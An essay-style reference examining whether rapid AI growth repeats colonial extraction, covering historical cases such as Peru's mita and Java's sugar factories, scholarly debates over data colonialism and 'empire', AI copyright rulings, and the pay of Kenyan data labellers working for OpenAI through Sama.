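# Does rapid AI growth repeat colonial extraction? The argument, the cases and the replies

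## What colonial extraction was and how to tell whether something repeats it

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and image generators by gathering a very large body of text, images or speech and adjusting a model a little at a time as it processes that material. Much of this data is the work of people who never dealt with the company. Training also takes labour, including data labelling, in which people sort, describe or rate material so that a model can learn from it. The calculations run on specialised chips, made with mined metals, in data centres that use large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. The industry's growth is unbridled to the extent that few binding limits apply to it. Binding limits are laws, permits or contracts that cap what a company takes, make it pay, or let someone else stop it. A company's own pledge does not count,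 since the company can drop it.

Critics compare the way AI firms obtain their inputs with the way colonial powers obtained silver, sugar and rubber. They argue that much of the labour and many of the minerals come from countries that European states once ruled, while most of the profit goes to a few firms in rich countries. Defenders of putting AI into wide use quickly, with few prior restrictions, reply that the exchange is voluntary, that critics often exaggerate their claims about resources, and that delay would harm poor countries most. To judge between them, we need to know what colonial extraction was and what would count as repeating it.

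### Colonialism, empire and extraction

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of colonialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes it as a practice of domination in which one people subjugates another. It traces the word to the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, because colonists usually settled in the new territory while remaining loyal to the old country. "Imperialism" comes from *imperium*, command, and often refers to control without much settlement, though writers do not distinguish the two words consistently. Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, identifies three features that recur in descriptions of colonial rule: domination, the imposition of the ruler's culture, and exploitation. He also warns that a narrow definition excludes peoples who suffered what they regard as colonial injustice, while a broad one counts almost any dealing between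 unequal countries as colonialism. Comparisons with the AI industry mostly run into the problem of a definition that is too broad.

Colonialism here means outsiders ruling or settling a territory and taking its land, labour or resources for their own benefit. An empire is a large state that governs diverse peoples on unequal terms, often through local intermediaries. This definition is close to that of the historians Burbank and Cooper (2011), who stress in *The Persistence of Empires* that empires preserved distinctions and hierarchy as they absorbed new peoples. Extraction means taking resources, labour or data from a place while most of the gain goes elsewhere. A mining company can do that without governing anyone, so showing that a business is extractive does not by itself show that it is colonial.

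Colonial powers had four main methods, which they usually combined. They forced people to work, through slavery or compulsory drafts. They seized land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Alexis de Tocqueville defended confiscating land and destroying crops in French Algeria, while admitting that the French were fighting more barbarously than their opponents. They set up trade monopolies, in which the state or a chartered firm such as the British East India Company controlled who could buy and sell. And they ruled through local people. Burbank and Cooper point out that a French official in rural Africa could do little without chiefs, guards and translators, who all sought some advantage of their own. Willing local partners were a normal part of colonial rule, so finding them in a modern case does little to show whether it repeats colonial extraction.

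### The Peruvian mita

Economists have tried to measure the lasting effects of such systems. The best-known attempt concerns the mining *mita*, a labour draft that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men, in rotation, to the silver mines of Potosí or to Huancavelica, which produced the mercury used to refine the silver. The quota was 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. Some travelled as far as 1,000 kilometres each way, for pay well below subsistence. Native leaders had to collect and deliver the men, and to pay in silver for any shortfall.

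Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used the edge of the drafted region as a natural experiment. Inside the line every community owed the same share of its men, and outside it none did. If the two sides were otherwise alike, a sudden change in living standards at the line points to the mita. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and the core of it is one equation:

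$$c_{idb} = \alpha + \gamma\,\text{mita}_d + X'_{id}\beta + f(\text{location}_d) + \phi_b + \varepsilon_{idb}$$

Here *c* is the outcome for household or child *i* in district *d*, near segment *b* of the boundary, and mita equals 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside. *X* contains elevation, slope and, when the outcome is consumption, household make-up. The function *f* accounts for gradual change across the map, φ accounts for differences between segments of the boundary, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient γ measures the jump in the outcome at the boundary.

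Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where climate and population also change, so Dell kept only the stretch that crosses the highlands of southern Peru. There, the two sides do not differ detectably in elevation, the share of indigenous households, or the tax rates that Spanish inspectors set in 1572, just before the draft began.

Household consumption in 2001 was around 25 percent lower inside the line. Stunting among schoolchildren was around 6 percentage points higher, in a region where about 40 percent of children were stunted. The stunting result is more reliable because it is based on roughly 100,000 children living within 50 kilometres of the line, while the consumption result is based on about 1,000 households. With the most flexible control for location, the consumption gap stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant.

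Dell proposes an odd explanation, that mita districts did worse partly because they had fewer large private estates. Spain discouraged estates there because their owners would have competed with the mita for workers. Outside those districts, estate owners had secure title and political connections, and they lobbied for roads that small farmers still use. Mita districts ended up with less schooling, fewer roads and more subsistence farming. Dell calls the link from estates to public services a hypothesis.

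The economic historians Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, dispute Dell's whole result. They followed 500 indigenous settlements across modern Peru and found that forced labour reduced local populations for about a century before they recovered. They found no lasting difference in landownership, literacy, road density or night-time light. They object mainly to Dell's boundary, which treats entire colonial provinces as drafted or exempt. Those provinces were defined more by who belonged to them than by fixed borders, and the settlement records show drafted and exempt communities scattered among each other.

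Later work does not resolve this. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, repeated the comparison with surveys from 2001 to 2019 and about 25 times as many households, and found a gap of around 30 percent. Their larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but they used Dell's boundary, so any errors in it would affect their results too. Random mistakes in coding districts would tend to obscure a real gap, though, and would not normally create a false one. Something probably does change near the boundary, but it is unclear whether the mita explains it. Even if it does, the harm can be reduced. Agüero and Campanario found that government cash transfers narrowed the income gap by 5.7 percentage points, and they found no significant income gap among households whose head was born in the 1990s.

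The evidence of harm at the time is much stronger. In *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, Carpio and Guerrero counted surnames on Peru's 2011 electoral roll and found over a third fewer in mita districts, which they attribute to deaths and mass flight.

### Sugar factories in Java

A second study, of an equally coercive system, found the opposite. From the early 1830s through the 1870s, the Dutch colonial state made peasants on Java grow export crops under the Cultivation System. Sugar cane went to 94 water-powered factories in the countryside. Villages within roughly four to seven kilometres of a factory had to give up to a fifth of their land to cane, often more in practice, and to supply workers. Private entrepreneurs ran the factories but had to sell their good sugar to the government, and other Europeans could not set up rival factories. At its peak, the System supplied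 over a third of Dutch government revenue. The Dutch had too few officials to manage some 10,000 villages, so they gave village heads new power over land and labour and paid them according to how much cane the village grew.

Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, studied what became of the places where the factories stood. The factories might have been built in places that were already richer, so the economists needed a fair comparison. Each factory needed a river, enough land suited to cane, and some distance from other factories, and many other sites along the same rivers met these conditions. They generated 1,000 alternative layouts that the Dutch could have built, and compared places near the real sites with places near the imaginary ones. They left out sites close to a modern sugar factory so that modern sugar production could not explain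 the result.

People within a few kilometres of a historical factory consume about 10 percent more per head than people more than 10 kilometres away, and men there are around 18 percentage points less likely to work in farming. Villages near a factory have more roads and railways and better-educated residents, and in 1980 they were more likely to have electricity and a high school. A separate comparison across the edges of the cane-growing areas separates the effect of forced cultivation from that of the factory. Villages that had to grow cane have more schooling and 10 to 15 percent more land in public use than villages just outside those areas, and their people are no poorer.

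The likely reasons are the industry and transport that sugar brought. Factories could sell their low-grade sugar locally, so food processors settled nearby, and they stayed after the sugar industry collapsed in the Great Depression. The Dutch also built roads and railways because sugar made them profitable, and these remained. Little of this happened in Peru, where conscripts left home to dig silver at a distant mine, or in the Congo, where rubber needed only cutting and drying before export. On this account, the decisive difference was how much processing and transport the colonisers had to build where people lived, not how kindly they treated them. Colombia may be another case. *Encomienda, the colonial state, and long-run development in Colombia* (Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez, 2026) links the encomienda, a grant that let Spanish settlers collect tribute and labour from indigenous people,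 to better long-run development through local institutions that raised public investment.

So extraction can leave harm, infrastructure or both. Dell and Olken think the System probably did great damage to the people it coerced, so the Java result does not justify it. Both studies compare heavily exploited places with less exploited ones inside the same colony. They do not measure the effect of colonialism as a whole, because any damage that spread evenly across the colony would not show up.

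### Three meanings of "continuation"

Before Spanish rule, the Inca state used the word *mita* for a labour duty that every married man owed for a few months a year, mostly in local farming and public works. Spain kept the name and the reliance on native leaders, but drew its conscripts from a much smaller region and sent them to work in mines. Whether the Spanish mita continued the Inca one depends on which of three claims a person means, and the same is true of whether AI growth repeats colonial extraction.

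One claim is that the same institution, such as a law, company, land title or office, persists from one period into the next. This claim needs a documented chain and some evidence that each link had an effect. Abad and Maurer fault research on colonial legacies for assuming such links without showing that they operated. The public land of Java's sugar villages is a decent example, since the gap between those villages and their neighbours was almost the same in 1980 and 2003. The two mitas are weaker examples, because Spain chose which districts to draft by its own criteria.

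A different claim is that new institutions work in the same way as old ones, whether or not they descend from them. The thesis of data colonialism, that turning human life into data for profit is a new stage of colonial appropriation, is largely a claim of this kind. Evidence for such a claim must show that the mechanisms match in who could refuse, who set the price and where the surplus went, and differences count as much as similarities. The matching features must also distinguish colonial rule from ordinary unequal trade, or the comparison has the problem that Butt describes.

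"Colonial" may also be meant only as a metaphor. A metaphor has to be apt, but it doesn't need historical evidence. It can draw attention to an imbalance of power, but it can't support a claim for compensation or a forecast.

### Five tests

The case studies put the same five questions to every example. The questions are this reference's own device and not an established method.

One test is whether people could refuse. People have little choice if refusing would ruin them. A man could escape the mita by leaving his community, but he would lose his land and often his family, and the authorities punished him severely if they caught him.

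One test is whether something was taken from people without their consent or without fair payment. Payment alone does not settle this, because colonial extraction could involve payment. Javanese villages received money for their cane, often more than they owed in land tax. Butt suggests comparing what people received with what they would have received if the two sides had dealt with each other extensively, by consent and without domination, which is a better baseline than a world without contact.

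Gain: who keeps the surplus? The Dutch treasury's share of the sugar money is the kind of figure to look for.

Legacy: what skills, industry or damage remain? After Peru and Java, the thing to check is whether any of the processing happens locally.

One test is whether the people affected can change the terms through courts or votes. Complaints of abuse in Java led to an official inquiry in the 1850s, but the decision was up to a government in The Hague that Javanese villagers could not vote for.

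A case is extractive if most of the gain leaves and little of use remains. It is colonial in how it works only if people also could not refuse or had no means of redress, because domination is what separated colonial rule from a bad bargain.

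## The argument that AI companies act like colonial powers, and historians' objections

Some writers who call AI companies colonial mean that firms from rich countries profit from inequalities that colonial rule left behind. Others regard data collection as a new kind of colonial seizure, wherever it happens, and still others use "empire" as a comparison they know is loose. Most of these writers do not mean that the companies govern anyone. The vocabulary is now common. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Rachel Adams's *The New Empire of AI* both came out in 2025, and Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" for the industry's power in an encyclical of May 2026.

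### From coloniality to data colonialism

The academic version of the idea starts with Aníbal Quijano, a Peruvian sociologist who argued from the late 1980s that independence had ended colonial government but not the hierarchies it created. Quijano called what remained *coloniality*. The term covers inequalities of race and wealth, and also Europeans' habit of mistaking their own way of seeing the world for universal reason and treating other ways as inferior.

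Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communications scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, brought this idea to the study of data in *Data colonialism* (2018), and expanded their thesis a year later in their book *The Costs of Connection*. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi had used the phrase "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They argue that companies that collect data are seizing a resource on the scale of the land that Europeans began to seize in the late fifteenth century.

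Other scholars describe the colonial element differently. In 2019 Michael Kwet used the term "digital colonialism" for the dependence of countries in the global South, especially in southern Africa, on software and platforms owned by US companies, which gain political, economic and cultural power from it. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, warned that algorithms can reproduce colonial structures of power, and urged AI researchers to use decolonial theory in their work on fairness and accountability. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), Couldry and Mejias compared these approaches with their own and worried that Kwet's account could be redescribed as ordinary surveillance capitalism in former colonies. Critics have since made a similar objection to Couldry and Mejias's account.

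### Couldry and Mejias's argument

On 1 December 2026 the two scholars published a short restatement of their case. In it, Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, reduce colonialism to two principles. With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Colonialism consists of a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of extractive elites, together with a mindset that justifies the seizure.
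2. AI companies take data and creative work on a worldwide scale, along with land and natural resources, and a small elite keeps most of the gain.
3. The companies and their supporters have a mindset that justifies this: they treat the material as free for the taking, and their own methods as the way to knowledge and progress.
4. So the AI industry is colonial, in the literal sense.

The claim about scale has plenty of support. In *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) give the examples of a worker whose employer scores every movement, a child whose mistakes stay on record with an education platform, and a woman whose fitness app sells what she enters. In *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab*, Couldry (2023) extended the idea to AI, which on this view treats everything people have ever communicated as its territory. In *Making data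 colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) illustrate the mindset with Google's remark that data is more like sunlight than oil, made a day after the company was fined for privacy violations. The comparison implies that nobody owns data, so nobody can object when a company collects it.

The weak step in the argument is its definition, which is too broad in the way Butt warned about. An oil multinational with wells on four continents, a few very rich shareholders and a claim to bring progress would meet both conditions. Couldry and Mejias might accept that. They rely on historians such as Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and colonial plantations were at the core of industrial capitalism, and they think colonialism and capitalism have never been separate. But a definition that covers most large international companies cannot show that AI companies are doing anything distinctive.

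Their 2019 article is stricter, because it also treats the subjection of human beings to external powers as central to colonialism. Most multinationals would not meet that condition, and AI companies have trouble meeting it too. Couldry and Mejias say that habit, convenience and social pressure, along with law, keep people inside data-collecting systems. These forces are much weaker than a labour draft. Two media scholars, Segura and Waisbord, objected in 2019 that methods without brutal physical violence are not colonialist, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias replied that colonial methods always varied, and that colonisers themselves came to rely less on violence and more on law and science. That is true, but the objection still holds if "domination" replaces "violence", because colonial laws worked only where the coloniser could enforce them on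 people who had no vote and often no standing in court.

### The Requerimiento and the "Accept" button

From 1513, Spanish expeditions in the Americas carried a legal text called the Requerimiento, or "requirement", which an officer read aloud to the people whose land the expedition had come to take. It told them to accept the Spanish crown and the supremacy of the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. They could not really choose, because the text was in a language they did not know. The reading was for the benefit of the Spanish, who could then describe a conquest as the lawful result of a refusal.

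Couldry and Mejias use this scene in two of their books as a precedent for online terms and conditions. The publisher's summary of Mejias and Couldry (2024), *Data Grab*, likewise compares clicking "Accept" without thinking to colonised people signing contracts they did not understand. The cases are alike in that the stronger party writes the document, the weaker party cannot read it or bargain over it, and a formality makes taking look like agreement.

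Someone who declines an app's terms loses the app, which may matter a great deal if an employer or school requires it, but does not lose land or freedom, as people who refused colonial rule could. Another problem, which affects the whole thesis as well as this comparison, is that colonised people knew they had been subjugated, while most users do not notice data collection until a journalist or researcher explains it. That could make users' consent even less meaningful, since nobody can refuse what they do not know about, but the wrong is then closer to deception than to conquest.

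Couldry and Mejias's argument does not depend on whether people consented to data collection, which they call "beside the point." Their 2019 article draws on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended colonialism with unusual frankness. Schmitt held that the conquest of the Americas did not follow existing law. The conquerors seized the land, claimed that their superior science and maps gave them a right to it, and built a new legal order on the seizure. Couldry and Mejias see the same sequence in data. Companies began to monitor people continuously, and lawmakers then regulated the details without questioning the monitoring. Even the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, relies on consent, which hardly works when companies combine thousands of scraps of data into predictions that nobody agreed to. Couldry and Mejias also oppose paying people for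 their data, because payment would make the collection look legitimate.

This position is consistent, but if neither consent nor payment can make data collection acceptable, the thesis no longer depends on the features that distinguish colonial taking from fair dealing. On this view, a user who freely sold data at a good price would still be a subject of data colonialism, even though a villager in Java who freely agreed to grow cane at a good price would not have been a victim of colonial extraction.

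### Training on books and the $1.5 billion settlement

The Requerimiento comparison also fits social media better than it fits AI training. Companies train models largely on material copied from the web or from collections of books, and most of the writers never clicked to accept any terms. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now treat almost everything artists, designers, musicians and writers create as available for training, and they consider this appropriation. American courts have had to decide a similar question.

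In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that authors had sued. William Alsup held that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made fair use of books when it trained on them. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and Alsup thought that training on books served a very different purpose from reading them. He did not, however, excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that their sales were harmed, but he added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing database. The court held that this was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand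 on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still an open question.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. The money compensates authors and publishers for the piracy and is not a licence fee for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a copy of a book may train on it without paying more.

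Part of the appropriation claim is well supported, since the companies did not ask permission and one of the largest used pirated copies. Couldry and Mejias could add that the rulings follow Schmitt's sequence, since judges are now legalising much of what companies had already done. But fair use is much older than AI, and it protects critics, teachers and parodists as well as technology companies. Copying a book also leaves the author with the book, whereas a Javanese village that gave up land for sugar cane could not grow rice on it. Authors lose the fee they might have charged, and perhaps readers, if a model's output competes with their work.

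The settlement matters most for the test of redress. Authors took a company to court and made it pay, which no mita conscript could have done. For writers with access to American courts, training on books can be extractive without being colonial. But the settlement covered only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office, and many foreign publishers never register theirs. An author in Lagos or Lima whose book was in the same pirated library could easily have received nothing. The exclusion of such authors is a narrower complaint than "AI companies have colonised human creativity", and easier to defend.

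### Hao's empires of AI

Karen Hao, a journalist who covered AI for MIT Technology Review and The Wall Street Journal, reaches a similar conclusion through reporting. *Empire of AI* draws on about 300 interviews and centres on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hao summarised its argument in an interview with The Intercept, which is itself suing OpenAI over the use of its articles:

1. Empires claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, control the flow of knowledge, and present themselves as the good empire that must defeat an evil one.
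2. The leading AI companies do all four of these things.
3. So the leading AI companies are empires of a new kind.

The resources include books, articles and photographs that people posted on sites such as Flickr without imagining that anyone would train an image generator on them. Data centres also use land, energy and water, though Hao has corrected a water figure in the book that was too high by a factor of 1,000. The labour comes from workers in Kenya and crisis-stricken Venezuela, who label data for a few dollars a day. On knowledge, Hao says that companies employ or fund most AI researchers and censor inconvenient findings.

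Hao's argument has a logical gap, because something can have the features that all empires share without being an empire. Other companies have had some of these features: tobacco companies funded research favorable to them, and clothing brands depend on badly paid workers abroad. The combination is rarer, but an American fruit or rubber company in the mid-twentieth century could have all four, including a mission against communism. People called those companies empires too, so Hao's use of the word has a long history, but that does not mean they were empires in the sense that Spain was.

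The claim about knowledge is also too strong. *Decolonial AI*, one of the founding texts of this literature, had an author employed by Google DeepMind. Hao might answer that this supports the point, since the paper mostly recommends better research practice and doesn't challenge the company's business. Corporate money probably narrows the questions researchers ask, but that is different from censorship.

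Hao's most original contribution is the idea of the good empire, which justifies its expansion by claiming to be better than its rivals. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao recalled that the British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French better than the British, and that each used this to justify taking land and labour. OpenAI began as a non-profit that would save AI from Google, and Silicon Valley companies later cast China as the rival. Each company says that it must grow quickly because someone worse will otherwise get there first. For this reason, Hao now describes each company as its own empire, whereas earlier reporting had applied the word to the whole industry.

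A company can have selfish reasons for saying that a worse rival would go ahead if it held back, and still be right. Some empires did treat their subjects worse than others, and a rival would often have seized a territory that one power left alone. But every competitor can use the same reasoning to justify speeding up, so it doesn't help an outsider decide which one to trust. It also leaves out the people whose land, work or data is at stake. The inhabitants of a territory had no part in deciding whether the British or the French took it. A company that relies on this argument owes the people affected separate evidence that its own haste makes them safer, and it also needs their agreement.

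### Companies that became rulers

Both arguments draw on a period when private companies colonised territory. Hao compares AI firms with the British East India Company, which began with trade, turned economic leverage into political leverage, and then ruled India with the backing of the British state. Company rule lasted closer to one hundred years than the couple of hundred Hao gives. The Company traded from 1600, became a territorial power in Bengal after 1757, and lost India to the crown in 1858.

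Couldry and Mejías (2026) describe in *Colonialismo de datos* how Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company ran telegraph lines in the late nineteenth century through the land of King Lobengula, ruler of the northern Ndebele in what is now Zimbabwe. The king's advisers suspected that the white men meant to tie him up with the wire. The Company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing copper wire, and the telegraph helped it coordinate its troops. By 1930 European settlers, some 5 percent of the population, owned about half the country, almost 200,000 square kilometres.

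These stories show that a useful network can become a tool of conquest and that a company can carry out the conquest, but they are less useful as forecasts. Both companies had royal charters and armed men, and they used force to turn their commercial position into rule. AI companies have grown close to the US government, which Hao finds alarming, but they do not tax or police anyone. A government that dislikes their terms can still fine or block them.

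### Slobodian's objections

The most thorough criticism of the colonial argument comes from Quinn Slobodian, a historian who shares many of its proponents' worries. In *Digital Bandung* (2026), an essay for The Ideas Letter, Slobodian welcomes the attention to land, energy and power, and grants that talk of empire can mobilise people, but thinks such talk explains little and relies on an oversimplified picture of what empires were.

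Like Burbank and Cooper, Slobodian stresses that empires delegated much of their rule to local partners, or *compradors*. He complains that Couldry and Mejias treat these partners as a passing feature of the early conquest, even though the whole system depended on them. Empires also traded, and silver from Potosí, where the mita conscripts worked, mattered largely because China wanted it and had little interest in other European goods.

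Slobodian is right about the history, but his objection is weaker than he supposes. His corrected account of empire makes it look more like the AI industry, in which outsourcing firms operate in Nairobi and governments court data centres. The objection weakens only the version of the argument in which villains plunder and everyone else is a victim. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 that this version treats formerly colonised countries as if they had no agency.

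The objection that users enjoy their devices is harder to answer. They get entertainment, contact with people they admire and fewer tedious errands. Couldry and Mejias write of a "myth of convenience", and Slobodian replies that the convenience is often real. This counts heavily against any claim that ordinary users are a colonised people. It has no bearing on workers who label violent text, or on a town that shares its water with a data centre. They may be harmed while others enjoy the product, much as European workers enjoyed sugar from the colonies.

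Slobodian's next objection is that many people whose data technology companies harvest also profit from it. More than half of Americans have a stake in the stock market, directly or through pensions and funds, and technology companies make up much of its value. Slobodian suggests calling these people "digital creoles", because they are both exploited and beneficiaries, and doubts that the history of empires offers a parallel. Many of them may own only a few shares, so this does not show that the gains are widely spread. Slobodian also limits the point to the global North. Data labellers in Kenya, for example, rarely have American pensions. If savers in rich countries share the profits and workers in poor ones do not, the objection weakens the claim that technology companies have colonised everyone but strengthens the claim that wealth flows from South to North.

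The most important objection is that "capitalism" already explains the facts. Poor countries have long worried that a foreign company would leave if they taxed or regulated it. Digital companies add new forms of dependence, but states have become better at controlling these companies, and Slobodian thinks the label "empire" adds little. The label also affects the remedy. Nation-states replaced empires, so someone who takes the comparison seriously ought to want stronger states, such as Brazil when it enforced its laws against Elon Musk's platform X. Slobodian's title refers to the 1955 conference at Bandung in Indonesia, where newly independent Asian and African states looked for a path between the two Cold War blocs. Couldry and Mejias helped to found a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, but they think technological sovereignty could be as much of a threat as data colonialism when governments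 practise it as nationalism.

### Essentialism, and whether the thesis is decolonial enough

Two further objections concern the theory itself. Calzati (2020), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, accuses Couldry and Mejias of essentialism, meaning that they treat colonialism, the data industry and the self as if each had a fixed inner nature, when all three vary across history. Calzati argues that they therefore lose sight of the material circumstances that produced each one. China is also an obvious difficulty for the theory, because foreign powers forced unequal treaties on it in the nineteenth century and it now has technology giants of its own.

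Couldry and Mejias answer that a general theory need not assume that everything happens the same way everywhere. They say companies and governments promote data collection in similar terms almost everywhere, which scholars who look only at local variation will miss. They also describe data colonialism as having two poles, China and the West. This addresses the complaint about generality but not the one about essence. Couldry and Mejias find the core of colonialism in a single vision of the world's resources that has lasted five centuries, while the methods, the places and the people in charge all changed. If so much can change, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that the core has stayed the same.

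The other objection comes from within decolonial thought, where the central problem is Europe's claim to see the world from a neutral, universal standpoint. The data colonialism thesis gives that claim less attention because it is chiefly about the extraction of resources. A liberal could accept the whole thesis and conclude that people need better privacy laws, or that each state should control its own data, without questioning whose knowledge counts. Couldry and Mejias do write of "cognitive injustice", the assumption that mass data collection is the only way to gain knowledge, and one of their two principles is a justifying mindset. But they treat that mindset as secondary, an excuse for seizing resources. The objection matters if the aim is to be faithful to Quijano, but it matters much less to whether AI companies take things from people unfairly.

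### The reply of December 2026

In their essay of 1 December, Couldry and Mejias concede to Slobodian that capitalism remains the system that orders the world, and that the present is not a mere copy of the past. But they deny that "colonialism" is only a loose metaphor here. They say they aim to trace the colonial continuities that led to this stage of capitalism.

They also consider it crucial to distinguish colonialism from empire, which concerns political structures. Their two principles of colonialism concern the seizure of assets and the mindset that excuses it, and neither requires a particular form of government. The distinction greatly weakens Slobodian's points about delegation and indirect rule, which are about how empires governed. It also separates their thesis from Hao's, since Hao calls the companies empires. But it leaves political domination out of their definition of colonialism,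 which makes the definition even broader.

The distinction also doesn't answer the objection that capitalism is explanation enough. To answer it, Couldry and Mejias need something that colonial history explains and the search for profit does not. They expect the new data colonialism to appear in the same places as the old colonialism, which might seem to qualify. But a company looking for low wages and weak regulation will go to poor countries anyway, and most poor countries are former colonies. A better test is whether companies prefer former colonies to equally poor places without that history, and whether something left by colonial rule, such as a language or a legal system, is the reason. Kenya might pass this test, because British rule is why so many educated Kenyans can label English text. Venezuela seems more likely to fail, because Spanish rule there ended two centuries ago and, by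 Hao's own account, people take the work because of a recent economic crisis.

### Where the data and the data centres are

Another difficulty is that many of the people whose words and pictures went into AI models live in the same countries as the companies' shareholders. English is the most common language in the web text used to train the models, and the United States has more data centres than any other country. An American company that copies American blogs is not a coloniser in the ordinary sense.

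Defenders of the thesis accept the point about geography but broaden the concept of colonialism. Couldry and Mejias say data colonialism can happen anywhere, because human life is everywhere, though its effects are worst where they overlap with older colonial damage. Their *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) applies the idea to American politics. Renata Ávila Pinto, who runs the Open Knowledge Foundation and has talked of digital colonialism for almost two decades, goes further in an interview for Green European Journal's *Digital Colonialism* (2026). Ávila Pinto says the issue was never South against North, and describes it as one per cent against the other ninety-nine.

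That may describe the technology industry fairly, but what it describes is inequality. If Californians can be both colonisers and colonised, the word "colonial" no longer refers to one people's domination of another, which set colonial rule apart from other kinds of exploitation. It is better to consider each input separately. Data, which gives the thesis its name, fits the colonial pattern worst, because companies gather it everywhere and often from the people who benefit most. Labelling work, minerals and some sites for data centres fit better, because companies often get these from poorer countries whose people have little say over the terms, and most of the profit is made elsewhere.

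This also limits what "continuation" can mean. Neither Hao nor Couldry and Mejias trace an institution from colonial rule to the AI industry. Couldry and Mejias mention a colonial legacy behind Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people in Africa and elsewhere free access to a limited set of websites, but operating in a former colony does not establish such a link. The comparison still works as a metaphor, and Hao sometimes claims little more than that. The abstract for Hao's earlier series, *AI Colonialism*, says that claiming the industry is repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas.

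The claim that AI companies extract as colonial powers did is plausible only for particular groups of workers and particular places, where people may have had no real choice and no court to turn to. It fails for the industry as a whole, because most users can refuse, many benefit, and some authors have won compensation.

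## Kenya: workers who label data for AI companies

Data labelling is one of the AI inputs that fit the colonial pattern better than data does. The best-documented case is Sama, a San Francisco company that began as a social enterprise in 2008. It employed people in Nairobi to label data for clients such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, and advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company. Journalists have seen its contracts and payslips, and economists have run a randomised trial of its jobs, so we know something about what the work paid and what the workers would have earned without it.

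### How the work reached Nairobi

Sama's contracts with OpenAI are the clearest example, because Perrigo (2023) described them in detail for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. By 2021 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-3, that wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, since it had been trained on hundreds of billions of words copied from the internet. That was too much text to clean by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a detector, a separate model that would judge whether a passage contained hate speech, violence or sexual abuse. Training it required a large number of passages that people had already labelled.

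From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI chose the material and paid by the hour. Sama hired the staff, organised their shifts and set their pay. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. The most junior workers, whom Sama called agents, read and labelled each passage, and quality analysts checked the labels. Some passages did not fit the categories. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a victim of sexual violence later appears to consent, but Perrigo found no record of an answer.

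Sama returned the labelled passages, and OpenAI trained the detector on them. The detector became part of ChatGPT, where it caught toxic text before users saw it. OpenAI also used the labelling work to clean the training data for its models. OpenAI employed none of the labellers. It told TIME that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. This made Sama an intermediary, as local chiefs were under colonial rule, but Sama was able to leave the role and ended its work for OpenAI early in 2022.

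### What the work paid

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, according to the contracts, and Sama confirmed the figure. Perrigo worked out the labellers' take-home pay from payslips and interviews. Sama gave a higher range but would not say which jobs paid near the top of it.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, minimum | $1.32 | 11% |
| Agent who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 12% |
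| Quality analyst who met every target | up to $2.00 | 16% |
| Sama's lowest figure | $1.46 | 12% |
| Sama's highest figure | $3.74 | 30% |

Most of the workers were agents, and they took home about a ninth of what OpenAI paid for their time. Some of the difference was tax, and Sama said the rate also had to cover offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Nobody outside Sama can say how much was profit without seeing its accounts.

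Doubling everyone's take-home pay would have cost OpenAI little. Leaving tax aside, it would have raised the hourly rate from $12.50 to between $13.82 and $14.50. At the original rate, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, so the total increase would have been between $21,000 and $32,000. About a year later, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion.

An agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, with a bonus of around $70 because the material was so explicit. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than an agent took home. Legal minimums are usually set before tax, so the real gap was smaller.

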